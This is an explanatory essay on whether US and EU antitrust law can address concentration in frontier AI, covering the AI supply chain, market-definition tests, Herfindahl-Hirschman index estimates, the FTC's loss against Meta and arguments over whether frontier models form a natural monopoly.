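# Frontier AI concentration and Big Tech monopoly: whether the problem is the same and whether antitrust can reach it

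## Antitrust law, platform monopolies and the AI industry

Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, limits what companies may do to gain or keep power over a market. For the past decade, its best-known targets have been large technology platforms such as Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, regulators and scholars have asked whether the same law can also deal with artificial intelligence. Only a few developers build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Those developers rely on a few companies for chips, data centres and access to users, including several platforms that governments had already taken to court. Scholars disagree on whether this is the same problem as platform monopoly, a different and larger problem, or not a monopoly problem.

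### The main rules

The US antitrust rules are old and short. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. In 1914 it added the Clayton Act and a law creating the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Taken literally, that would cover almost any contract, so the Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. The FTC's guide to the antitrust laws gives the example of a partnership between two people, which in a sense restrains trade but may be lawful. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids as illegal "per se". They accept no justification for these agreements and can send the people responsible to prison for up to ten years.

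Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans monopolization and attempted monopolization, including by a single firm acting alone. Size by itself is not illegal. To prove monopolization, a plaintiff must show that the firm has monopoly power and that its conduct went beyond competing well. Monopoly power means substantial and lasting market power in a defined market. Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing its customers.

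Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend ...". The word "may" allows the government to challenge a deal based on predicted harm to competition. Since 1976, companies planning large deals have had to notify the government in advance. The FTC can also enforce a ban on "unfair methods of competition". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law*, the Supreme Court reads that phrase to cover some conduct that violates only the spirit of the Sherman Act.

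Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position, so an authority must show that a company has significant market power before it can object to any of the company's conduct. In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2024) expected this to be difficult to show in AI cases for some time.

### Consumer welfare and the neo-Brandeisians

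Congress wrote the American antitrust statutes in general terms and left judges to decide which conduct breaks them, so much depends on what judges think the law is for. *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), which Lina Khan wrote as a law student at Yale before she chaired the FTC, traces how their view changed.

Through the 1960s the courts mostly took a structural view. They assumed that a market with a few big firms leads to bad conduct, because such firms can easily coordinate, keep newcomers out and squeeze suppliers and workers. Judges blocked mergers because of the market structure that would result. Lawyers and economists around the University of Chicago rejected this view. They argued that firms grow large mostly because large firms are efficient, and that a firm that overcharges attracts competitors. Robert Bork, the most influential of the lawyers, argued in *The Antitrust Paradox*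 (1978) that the only legitimate goal of antitrust was to maximize consumer welfare. The Supreme Court adopted the phrase in 1979. The government's 1968 merger guidelines had aimed to preserve competitive market structures, but in 1982 the Reagan administration rewrote them around market power.

Bork's definition of "consumer welfare" counted a monopoly's owners as consumers too, so money moving from overcharged buyers to those owners did not count as a loss. The courts settled on a meaning closer to ordinary usage. Under what lawyers now call the consumer welfare standard, judges ask how a firm's conduct affects consumers, chiefly through price, output and quality. In 2007 a bipartisan commission told Congress that the state of the antitrust laws was "sound", which Khan's *The End of Antitrust History Revisited* (2020) treats as the point of greatest agreement.

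The standard is broader than critics sometimes allow. Hovenkamp (2021), one of its leading defenders, describes its goal as the largest output that sustainable competition can support, whether one measures output by quantity, quality or innovation. Khan concedes part of this, noting that the FTC alleged harm to innovation in roughly a third of its merger cases over a decade. But she objects that such concerns are rarely the main basis for a case outside mergers, because prices are much easier to measure.

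The neo-Brandeisians, including Khan, want antitrust to limit private economic and political power as well as prices. They take their name from Louis Brandeis, who sat on the Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939 and wrote of a "curse of bigness". Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, used the phrase as the title of a 2018 book. *Tim Wu's Morality Play*, a critical review from the Niskanen Center, highlights the book's proposal for a flat ban on mergers that leave fewer than four major firms in a market.

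Wu makes a more lawyerly argument in *After Consumer Welfare, Now What?* (2018). Wu contends that nobody can measure welfare, so a law that tells judges to maximize it gives them an impossible job. Wu thinks they should instead act as referees and ask whether a practice is part of the competitive process or an attempt to suppress it. Wu also quotes Judge Learned Hand, who held in the 1945 Alcoa case that Congress had thought great industrial consolidations "inherently undesirable, regardless of their economic results". Melamed and Petit replied that Wu misunderstands how antitrust already works under the consumer welfare standard. They are right that courts already ask about the competitive process, but Wu acknowledges this and wants to remove the further requirement of showing harm to consumers.

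The difference matters in practice for AI. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that an index of quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. A judge who looks for overcharged consumers will therefore find few of them, and will have less to examine than a judge who worries about industrial consolidation.

### What Khan saw in Amazon

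Amazon kept its prices low and customers loved it. Khan argued in her article that the company had still gained power over its market in two ways that courts were poorly equipped to notice.

One was pricing below cost to grow. Amazon lost money for its first seven years, and investors kept buying the stock. The Chicago School had taught courts that such a strategy is irrational, since the predator loses money with no assurance of getting it back. By the early 1990s the Supreme Court required anyone suing over predatory pricing to show that the predator would recoup its losses by raising prices later. Khan thinks this reasoning is wrong for platforms, because many of them have network effects, meaning the product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Facebook is worth joining because other people are on it, and Amazon's product reviews improve as more shoppers write them. An early lead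 in such a market tends to widen, so it is worth losing money to get one. The platform can then recoup its losses years later, on different products, or through personalized prices that are hard for courts to detect.

AI developers have also run up losses on a scale that recalls early Amazon. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noted in *Artificial Power* (2025) that OpenAI had lost $5 billion while investors valued it at $300 billion. Losses alone do not establish predatory pricing. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, is the fullest statement of the case against alarm. It attributes the losses mainly to investment in research and growth. This matters in court because most appeals courts compare a firm's price with its average variable cost, roughly what it costs to serve one more customer.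 A lab that earns a margin on each answer would pass that test, even if it spends far more than that margin on its next model.

The other route Khan describes is owning a marketplace while competing on it. More than two million outside merchants sold through Amazon by 2015, and Amazon could see what each of them sold. One merchant sold Pillow Pets, stuffed-animal pillows modeled on football mascots, and was selling up to a hundred a day. Just before the holidays, Amazon began offering the same item at the same price and gave its own listing better placement, and the merchant's sales dropped to twenty a day. Khan acknowledges that ordinary shops also copy their suppliers' successful products with house brands, but they mostly know what people bought. Amazon also knows what shoppers searched for without finding and what they put in their baskets but didn't buy.

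She mentions in passing a third-party report that Amazon watched which start-ups were using more of its cloud service and used this to choose investments. The report is still relevant because a cloud company that rents computing capacity to an AI developer, invests in it and builds rival models can observe its customer's business in a similar way.

Khan offered two remedies and thought legislators had to choose between them. They could try to keep platform markets competitive, for instance by presuming predation whenever a dominant platform sells below cost and by barring it from markets in which it serves its rivals. Or they could accept that one or two firms will dominate and regulate those firms as common carriers, which must serve everyone on equal terms. Her critics deny that any remedy was needed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust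 Reform* argues that Amazon's pricing was not predatory and that its expansion into delivery and its own brands benefited consumers. That may well be right for the Pillow Pets buyer, but Khan was concerned about the merchants, and about what happens to shoppers once merchants have nowhere else to sell.

### The AI stack

People debating AI monopoly often talk past each other because AI products come out of a chain of separate markets, which analysts call the AI stack. Each layer supplies something the next one needs.

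| Layer | What it supplies | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making | Factories that turn designs into chips | TSMC |
| Chips | Processors and memory for AI | Nvidia; SK Hynix in memory |
| Cloud | Data centres that rent out compute, the capacity to train and run models | Amazon, Microsoft |
| Models | The trained systems themselves | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Applications | Assistants and tools that people use directly | ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) |
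| Distribution | Search engines, phones and office software through which people reach applications | Google, Apple |

The table understates the reach of Google, which designs its own AI chips, runs one of the three big clouds, trains frontier models and owns both a search engine and a phone operating system. Economists call this vertical integration. The worry is foreclosure, where a company uses its control of an input or outlet to shut rivals out of a connected market by refusing to deal with them or raising their costs. The OECD expects integrated AI firms to have opportunities to favour their own products and bundle them with products customers already buy. But integration can also bring competition. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's chips challenge Nvidia, which previously had the market almost to itself.

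Firms at the top of the table are hard to bypass. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* describes multi-year contracts that reserve capacity at TSMC and the memory makers for Nvidia and the largest cloud companies, which a newcomer could not match in any reasonable time. The essay finds no comparable lock-in for models, which customers can swap more easily.

### Natural monopoly and the concentration index

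A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. If $C(Q)$ is the cost of producing a quantity $Q$, the condition is

$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2)$$

for any way of splitting the output between two firms. Suppose every supplier has to spend a fixed sum $F$ before selling anything and then $c$ for each unit. One firm serves the whole market for $F + cQ$, while two firms need $2F + cQ$ between them. The second $F$ duplicates something that already exists, like a second railway beside the first. Tejas Narechania, a legal scholar, argued in 2022 that machine learning has this shape, since training a model costs a lot and each answer very little. The arithmetic assumes that the latecomer's $F$ is as large as the leader's, however, and it gives no credit for anything a rival does better or for the pressure it puts on prices.

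To describe how concentrated a market already is, antitrust agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). One squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with very many small sellers scores close to zero. A merger between firms with shares $a$ and $b$ raises the index by $2ab$, the difference between $(a+b)^2$ and $a^2 + b^2$. Squaring gives large firms more weight relative to their shares. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), citing the research firm TrendForce, reported that TSMC had 72.5 percent of the market for making other companies' chips. That share alone contributes about 5,256 points.

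The HHI depends heavily on how one defines the market. If the market includes only four frontier developers, each with a quarter of the business, the HHI is 2,500. The same industry scores lower if the market also includes makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If the four then hold 15 percent each and ten smaller developers hold 4 percent each, the HHI is 1,060.

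### Three accounts of AI concentration

Neo-Brandeisian writers see AI concentration as a continuation of the platform monopolies. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman set out the economics in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In Goldstein and Salib's summary of their work, expensive training runs deter competitors, cheap or free products attract users, and data from those users improves the model, until a small lead becomes unassailable. AI Now focuses more on who owns the infrastructure. In 2025 it revisited the start-ups that had seemed ready to disrupt the market two years earlier and found that the important players were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and two developers backed by Big Tech money, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *AI and Market Concentration*, the Open Markets Institute calls for stricter merger control, break-ups where necessary, and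 regulation of cloud computing as a public utility.

If these writers are right, the same few companies or their partners should still lead in several years, independent developers should become more dependent on them, and prices should rise once the challengers have gone. Much depends on whether an investor counts as an owner. Goldstein and Salib object that no large backer, including Microsoft, fully controls the developers it funds, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel about as often as they cooperate. Caffarra thinks influence well short of control can still weaken a rival, because a partner sees the rival's research early and has a say in its direction.

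Writers on power concentration use the term to mean a small group gaining unchecked control over decisions that affect everyone, with or without a monopoly in any market. In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar (2025) observes that power is still fairly spread out, with no country earning more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earning even one percent. Automation could change that. In *New 80k problem profile*, a summary of the argument, Hadshar writes that AI lowers the value of human labour, lets small groups command large AI workforces, and might give one developer a huge lead if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

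On this account, danger will grow as AI can do more work and as any one group's lead widens, whatever happens to prices. That group could as easily be in a government as in a company. The proposed remedies look unfamiliar to an antitrust lawyer. In *AI-enabled power grabs*, the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, which also published Hadshar's profile, recommends safeguards that stop military AI systems from taking part in a coup, and no competition authority has a rule about that.

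Goldstein and Salib argue that the market is competitive and will probably stay so. They expect fast followers, developers that match a frontier model some months later at lower cost, to keep prices down and prevent any one developer from leading for long. Jonathan Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, defends the partnerships between platforms and AI developers as a sensible division of labour, in which platforms supply money and computers and developers supply ideas. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* adds that several years of investigations have found little evidence of lasting market power.

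Barnett also argues from history that digital leaders fall suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did. His example of Facebook is weaker. The share of American teenagers using it fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022, but in the same survey Instagram, which Facebook's parent company also owns, rose from 52 to 62 percent. Facebook's decline among teenagers therefore doesn't show that its parent company lost its position.

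Both sides could be right about the layer of the industry they examine. Goldstein and Salib consider only the market for models and leave out chips, cloud and the effects of vertical integration, where AI Now and Open Markets find much of their evidence. The OECD reports vigorous competition among models and heavy concentration in the inputs, which suggests that both sides are right. However, a competitive market would not settle Hadshar's worry. In one future that Goldstein and Salib describe, AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin margins but are still immensely powerful.

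## Defining the market and measuring concentration

OpenAI's or Nvidia's market share depends on which products the market includes. US courts include products that consumers treat as reasonably interchangeable, a standard that lawyers can dispute for years. An AI developer is one of three or four sellers under a narrow definition but has a negligible share under a very wide one.

### The hypothetical-monopolist test

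Courts usually define a market with the hypothetical-monopolist test. They ask whether a single firm that controlled a group of products would profit from a small but lasting price rise, commonly 5 percent, above the competitive level. The market is the smallest group of products for which the answer is yes. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the FTC's case against Meta, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains the test with pencils. Pencils are a market if a firm that made every pencil would gain by charging 5 percent more, but if so many people would switch to pens that the increase would be unprofitable, the market includes pens.

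How many is too many depends on the firm's margin. Suppose it charges $1 for something that costs 40 cents to supply, so it earns 60 cents on each sale. After a 5 percent rise it earns 65 cents. If $L$ is the fraction of sales it loses, the rise pays when

$$0.65\,(1-L) > 0.60, \quad \text{so} \quad L < 7.7\%$$

If the product cost 80 cents to supply, the firm could lose up to 20 percent of its sales and still increase its profit. A firm with a high margin loses more profit on each customer who leaves, so a modest amount of switching is enough to widen the market definition.

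Many AI products are free, so a 5 percent price increase would leave their price at zero. For free products, courts instead ask whether the monopolist would make the product about 5 percent worse, for example by adding ads. Boasberg admits that nobody can observe the answer directly.

### Four candidate markets

If one firm owned all frontier models and raised its prices, customers could switch to the fast followers' open-weight models, which Goldstein and Salib count as competitors. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models cost 90 percent less than closed models of similar ability.

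Most customers nevertheless paid for the closed ones. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. Closed models handled on average 80 percent of the tokens (the word fragments developers pay for), at about six times the price of open models. Customers who already pay six times as much probably won't switch because of a further 5 percent increase. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also found demand fairly insensitive to price, with many users willing to pay extra for quality or stability.

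Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate of the short-run price elasticity is just above one, meaning a 5 percent price rise would cut use by slightly more than 5 percent. At the 60-cent margin above, that rise would be profitable, and frontier models could be their own market. But the test assumes a lasting price rise, and companies need time to try a replacement and rewrite their software around it. A seller whose customers would cut back so little would normally have raised its prices already, so either customers do leave in the longer run or developers are keeping prices down to grow.

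A market of all general-purpose models would pass the test more easily, since the monopolist would lose only customers who gave up on AI or went back to older methods. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that some new models on OpenRouter mainly took business from competing models, which suggests a broad market. Others mainly attracted new users, which suggests that some models do jobs for which customers saw no good alternative. Many apps used several models at once, but this may not mean that switching is easy, because later work by Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrate their use on one model and seem to use others mainly to experiment.

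A court does not have to choose between the narrow and the broad market. *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026), which supports the FTC in the Meta appeal, points out that light beer and all beer might both pass the test. It argues that the important question is where the conduct at issue reduced competition. A merger between two frontier developers could harm customers who need the best model even if everyone else has plenty of choice.

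Consumer chatbots are harder to assess because so many people use them for free. A monopolist would presumably add advertising or tighten the limits on free use, and some people would go back to a search engine. An economist could pay people to use their chatbot less and record what they open instead, as Meta's expert did with Facebook. Even then, it isn't obvious how to calculate market shares. Counting users gives an app that someone opens once a month the same weight as one they use every day. Boasberg preferred time spent for social networks, where more time means more ads, but a good assistant may take less time than a bad one.

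The widest candidate market is all cognitive work, including work done by people. Workers belong in the market for a task if they cost about the same as a model, but not if the model does the task for a hundredth of their wage, because a 5 percent rise in the model's price would then send almost no customers back to them. If an AI monopolist raised its price close to the wage, some customers would start hiring people again, and the monopolist could cite this as evidence of competition.

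Antitrust lawyers call this mistake the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 Supreme Court case. Du Pont's cellophane cost two to seven times as much as other flexible wrappings, but the majority put them all in one market because buyers might switch if cellophane became more expensive. Any monopolist raises its price until a further increase would drive away too many customers, so at a monopoly price some other product will always look like a substitute. The test therefore has to start from the competitive price. The sixfold premium for closed AI models is in the same range as cellophane's, though several companies charge it and some of it surely pays for better models.

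### Shares and the index

Suppose a court settles on frontier models, and four developers hold 35, 30, 25 and 10 percent of sales. These are invented figures. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is

$$35^2 + 30^2 + 25^2 + 10^2 = 1{,}225 + 900 + 625 + 100 = 2{,}850$$

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.5. If the two smallest developers merge, the new firm has 35 percent of the market and the index rises by $2 \times 25 \times 10 = 500$, to 3,350, about the same as in a market with three equal firms.

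Defining the market more widely lowers both the index and the number of points a merger adds to it. If the same four developers held only 60 percent of the market, the merger would add 180 points instead of 500. If the market were all cognitive work and AI had 5 percent of it, the four would contribute about seven points to the index.

US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. According to *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of concentration in blockchains, that was also the threshold from 1982 to 2010. The agencies then used 2,500 until December 2023. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculated that the index for language-model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent, and the share of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, rose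 from zero to 13 percent. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated", which was correct under the 2010 guidelines, but it is still highly concentrated under the current ones.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the index for frontier-model usage in July 2026 near 1,150, on the other side of the threshold. The paper tries to measure concentration across the whole AI stack on one scale. Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, collected market shares from public statistics and market-research firms, published the code, and graded each figure by how directly it was observed. A government count of gallium production gets the top grade, "measured", while cloud revenue, which Akimitsu uses in place of installed computing capacity, gets the lowest, "proxy".

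Where a source lumps small suppliers together, Akimitsu leaves their combined share out of the index, as if it belonged to a great many tiny firms. Each index is therefore a lower limit for the data behind it. The index for models isn't a lower limit for the real market, because its data come from an unusual group of customers. Akimitsu used OpenRouter, where the largest provider had 19 percent of usage in July and no other reached 16. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter carries just under 1 percent of all language-model use. Its data don't include a bank that contracts directly with a model developer or someone who pays for a ChatGPT subscription. The software developers who use OpenRouter have chosen a service whose selling point is easy switching.

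OpenRouter's traffic can also change quickly. Closed models had 80 percent of it on average in Nagle and Yue's data, but Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent by July 2026. On a small platform, a few heavy users could account for much of that change, though the whole market may have moved that fast. Akimitsu warns that the figure is a snapshot of one platform, but still treats models as the least concentrated part of the industry in the paper's introduction.

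Du's shares, such as OpenAI's 34 percent, are also rough indications at best. The three datasets Du describes contain prices, training costs and technical details of models, none of which would show how much each company sells.

Other indexes use counts that are less closely tied to sales. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted relationships between organizations, such as who supplies whom. Among 1,204 organizations that work on models, the top tenth had about 85 percent of the links, yet the index was only 360. The paper notes that weighting by revenue would probably raise it. Akimitsu also calculated an index from the number of frontier models each developer released, using data from the research group Epoch AI. It came to about 490 in 2025, roughly what 20 developers releasing equal numbers of models would produce. This calculation gave a model that hardly anyone used the same weight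 as one with hundreds of millions of users. It also used "frontier" much more loosely than most people do, since the sample had 164 such models in a single year.

| What the researchers counted for models | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships between organizations (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*) | n/a | 360 |
| Models released, by developer, 2025 (Akimitsu) | n/a | about 490 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | 19% | about 1,150 |
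| Language-model services, early 2026 (Du) | 34% | 2,086 |
| Models released, by country, 2026 to July (Akimitsu) | n/a | about 5,539 |

The country index is more than ten times the developer index because nearly all the developers are Chinese or American. Akimitsu reports a rise from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure is provisional and based on only 23 models. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. Those counts give an index of a little over 4,000, which is still high. The threshold of 1,800 means little here because companies in the same country, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, compete fiercely with each other. The country index is useful instead for assessing how many governments could restrict most of the world's supply of advanced models, which for now is two.

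### Chokepoints behind the models

Concentration rises steeply among the suppliers behind the models. Akimitsu's figures for them come mostly from market-research firms and describe 2025.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
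| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

High-bandwidth memory is fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor. Lithography machines print the circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind that uses extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. Akimitsu gives no index for AI processors themselves but reports that one firm, which can only be Nvidia, supplies about 86 percent. Squaring that share alone gives nearly 7,400.

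The cloud figure is the only one here that bears on who owns the computers, but it is a somewhat doubtful measure of ownership because it counts revenue from renting them out. Companies such as Meta and Google also have data centres full of machines for their own use. Those machines earn no cloud revenue, and a developer that needs capacity can't rent them.

Akimitsu measures concentration in minerals, at the far end of the chain, by country instead of by company. China makes about 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips, and processes 90 percent of rare earths and 93 percent of graphite. The Chinese government can stop all of the country's producers from exporting at once, even though they may well compete on price. In 2023 it began to require licences for gallium exports, and in 2024 it banned sales to the United States.

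A higher price would hardly matter to chip makers. Akimitsu shows this with a standard result from the theory of costs. If $C$ is the cost of making a product, $p_i$ the price of one input and $\theta_i$ that input's share of the cost, then

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i$$

If gallium were 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would make the chip about 0.1% more expensive. But a manufacturer couldn't make the chip without gallium, so the danger is losing the supply, which an inquiry into overcharging would miss.

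Akimitsu also found that geology explains little of this. China has 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, which is common, but Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. Other countries could rebuild that capacity, but the incumbent could undercut a new refinery until it failed.

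Akimitsu concludes that antitrust can't reach the most concentrated layers, because they are in foreign or state hands, and that export controls and industrial policy must be used instead. This is plainly right for Chinese refining, since no American court can order a foreign government to sell gallium. It is less convincing for companies. Nvidia is American, and since the Alcoa case of 1945 US courts have also applied the Sherman Act to foreign firms that meant to affect American trade and did. The harder obstacle with ASML is that it seems to have become a monopolist by building a machine that nobody else can build, which is legal anywhere, and a court can't create a competitor.

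### From concentration to power

A high index doesn't prove that a firm has power over prices. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's (2019) warning that markets can become concentrated because efficient firms win customers, so one has to ask why concentration rose in each case. Steven Berry and co-authors similarly criticized economists that year for inferring market power directly from market structure. National figures can also mislead. One study that Akimitsu discusses found that concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally, where many people shop.

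Akimitsu answers that buyers can't work around any layer of the AI stack, so a high concentration index shows a real bottleneck. This is persuasive for lithography, but it doesn't help with models, because people disagree about whether buyers can work around the frontier ones.

A low index can also be misleading. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it charged 55 cents per million tokens of input, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. Both were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Du infers that OpenAI's price had reflected market power, since DeepSeek could hardly have charged so little if reasoning were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek was covering its costs and that its product was comparable, and the price alone can't establish either. If Du is right, OpenAI charged far above cost for a few months while the market-wide index was falling.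 How long such an advantage can last depends on whether the market tends toward a single supplier.

### How the FTC lost to Meta

The FTC's case against Meta shows how much a plaintiff can lose at the market-definition step. The agency sued in 2020 over Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It argued that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and that its only competitors were Snapchat and a little-used app called MeWe. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time.

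Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, finding that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market. By then Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. They mostly watched short videos by strangers, as they did on TikTok. The economist John List, an expert for Meta, had recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid cut their use by about two-thirds. YouTube gained the most time, followed by Meta's other app and then TikTok. Boasberg acknowledged that none of the evidence directly measured whether users would leave over a small drop in quality, but he found it strong enough to define the market this way.

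That decided the case, because Meta had only about 30 percent of the time people spent in the wider market. Even with YouTube excluded from the market, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54 percent, and the Supreme Court has never found monopoly power at a share below 75 percent. Boasberg therefore didn't need to decide whether buying Instagram had been anticompetitive.

The economists who support the FTC accuse Boasberg of the Cellophane fallacy. If the purchases preserved a monopoly, then Facebook in the 2020s was already worse than it would have been under competition, and users were more willing to leave. When Meta removed all ads for some users, they spent only 7 percent more time on Facebook. Boasberg took this as a sign that people barely minded the ads, but the economists took it to mean that Meta gave up little by keeping them, which is consistent with monopoly power. The American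 Antitrust Institute (2026), which wants stronger enforcement, objects to the weight Boasberg gave to experiments on how people shift their time. These criticisms are serious, but the FTC has a difficulty too, because nobody knows how good Facebook would have been if it had competed with an independent Instagram.

In January 2026 the FTC gave notice of its appeal, which is before the federal appeals court in Washington. The agency mainly argues that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta was a monopolist when the FTC sued, rather than when the case came to trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). Meta filed its defence of the ruling in August (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026). A week later, before the court had scheduled oral argument, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting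 Meta. In October the FTC again asked the judges to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

Timing may matter more for AI than for social media. Suppose the FTC had sued OpenAI in early 2023, when by Du's estimate it had 65 percent of the market. One federal appeals court treats that share as enough for an initial showing of market power. Three years later, well before a case as slow as Meta's would have come to trial, the share was 34 percent. Under Boasberg's rule the FTC would have lost, even if OpenAI had broken the law in the meantime. A chip supplier with 86 or 90 percent of its market could lose much more share before trial without defeating the case against it.

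## Testing whether frontier models are a natural monopoly

OpenAI's falling share doesn't rule out a natural monopoly. A market can have several sellers for years and still end up with one, if the largest can always serve customers more cheaply. Whether that happens with frontier models depends largely on what they cost to build and run and how quickly a latecomer can catch up.

### The case for a natural monopoly

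Narechania argued in 2022 that because training is expensive and answers are cheap, the average cost of an answer keeps falling as use grows. In a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, Narechania concludes that machine-learning applications "seem computationally subadditive". Economists call costs subadditive when one supplier can serve a market more cheaply than two. Narechania also expects the data feedback loop to favour the first product on the market, because it can learn from users before any competitor does. But Narechania conceded that developing software costs little compared with building a power plant and a grid, so a second developer wastes less than a second electricity company would. Training runs have since become expensive enough to weaken that concession.

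Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, reached a similar view of the most capable models. They added economies of scope, which exist when one firm can make two products more cheaply than two specialists could:

$$C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y)$$

The same model can check computer code and plan a holiday, so a company that trained a separate model for each job would pay for much of the work twice. In a footnote, they said a single producer would be most efficient but would also have a great deal of market power. They considered network effects "relatively minor" compared with economies of scale. They expected intense competition behind the frontier.

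*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), written for the research organization RAND, draws up general criteria for a natural monopoly and applies them to the way developers make pre-trained models. Goldstein and Salib object that the whole literature on this question predates reasoning models and DeepSeek's cheap open-weight releases.

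### The cost of a second model

Goldstein and Salib suppose that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train and that answering ChatGPT's users costs about $5 billion. They argue that a $1 billion training run won't keep competitors out when revenue is more than $10 billion. But their figures satisfy the condition for a natural monopoly, which is that one developer can serve everyone for less than two can. One developer would spend $6 billion, with $1 billion going to training and $5 billion to answering users. Two developers would each spend $1 billion on training and split the $5 billion, for a total of $7 billion, about 17 percent more.

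Any training cost above zero would give the same result, as long as dividing the running costs between the two doesn't change their total. The formal test is very easy to pass, so the useful questions are how large the waste is and how long it lasts. Four developers, roughly the number now at the frontier, would together spend $9 billion, 50 percent more than one would.

One can also ask how many developers could cover their costs. If $R$ is the market's revenue, $V$ its running costs and $F$ what each developer must spend regardless of sales, the number is at most

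$$n = \frac{R - V}{F}$$

With revenue of $10 billion, the market supports five developers. If each developer also has to spend $1.5 billion on research and failed training runs, $F$ rises to $2.5 billion and the market supports two. If a price war then cuts revenue to $7 billion, no developer covers its costs. The extra figures are invented, but they show that a fairly small change in what counts as a fixed cost can turn a competitive market into one with room for very few firms.

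Vipra and Korinek point out that many published estimates of training costs cover only the final training run and omit the trial runs that led to it. DeepSeek's figure of just over $5 million for its V3 model has been controversial for the same reason. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published figures omit research too, and that since DeepSeek has done the research, anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. That is true of V3, but a developer that wants to stay near the frontier needs new research every year. Goldstein and Salib attribute the labs' losses mainly to research and growth. If a lab can't cut that research without losing its customers, the cost of the research belongs in $F$.

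An article they cite put OpenAI's combined training and running costs at up to $7 billion for 2024. If running models accounted for $5 billion of that, training cost $2 billion, and a second developer would add 29 percent to the total instead of 17 percent.

Still, a second lab's research isn't wasted the way a second railway on the same route is, because the two labs will try different methods. Goldstein and Salib argue that even the best experts can't predict which methods will work, so society gains when several companies make large bets, even if most of those bets fail.

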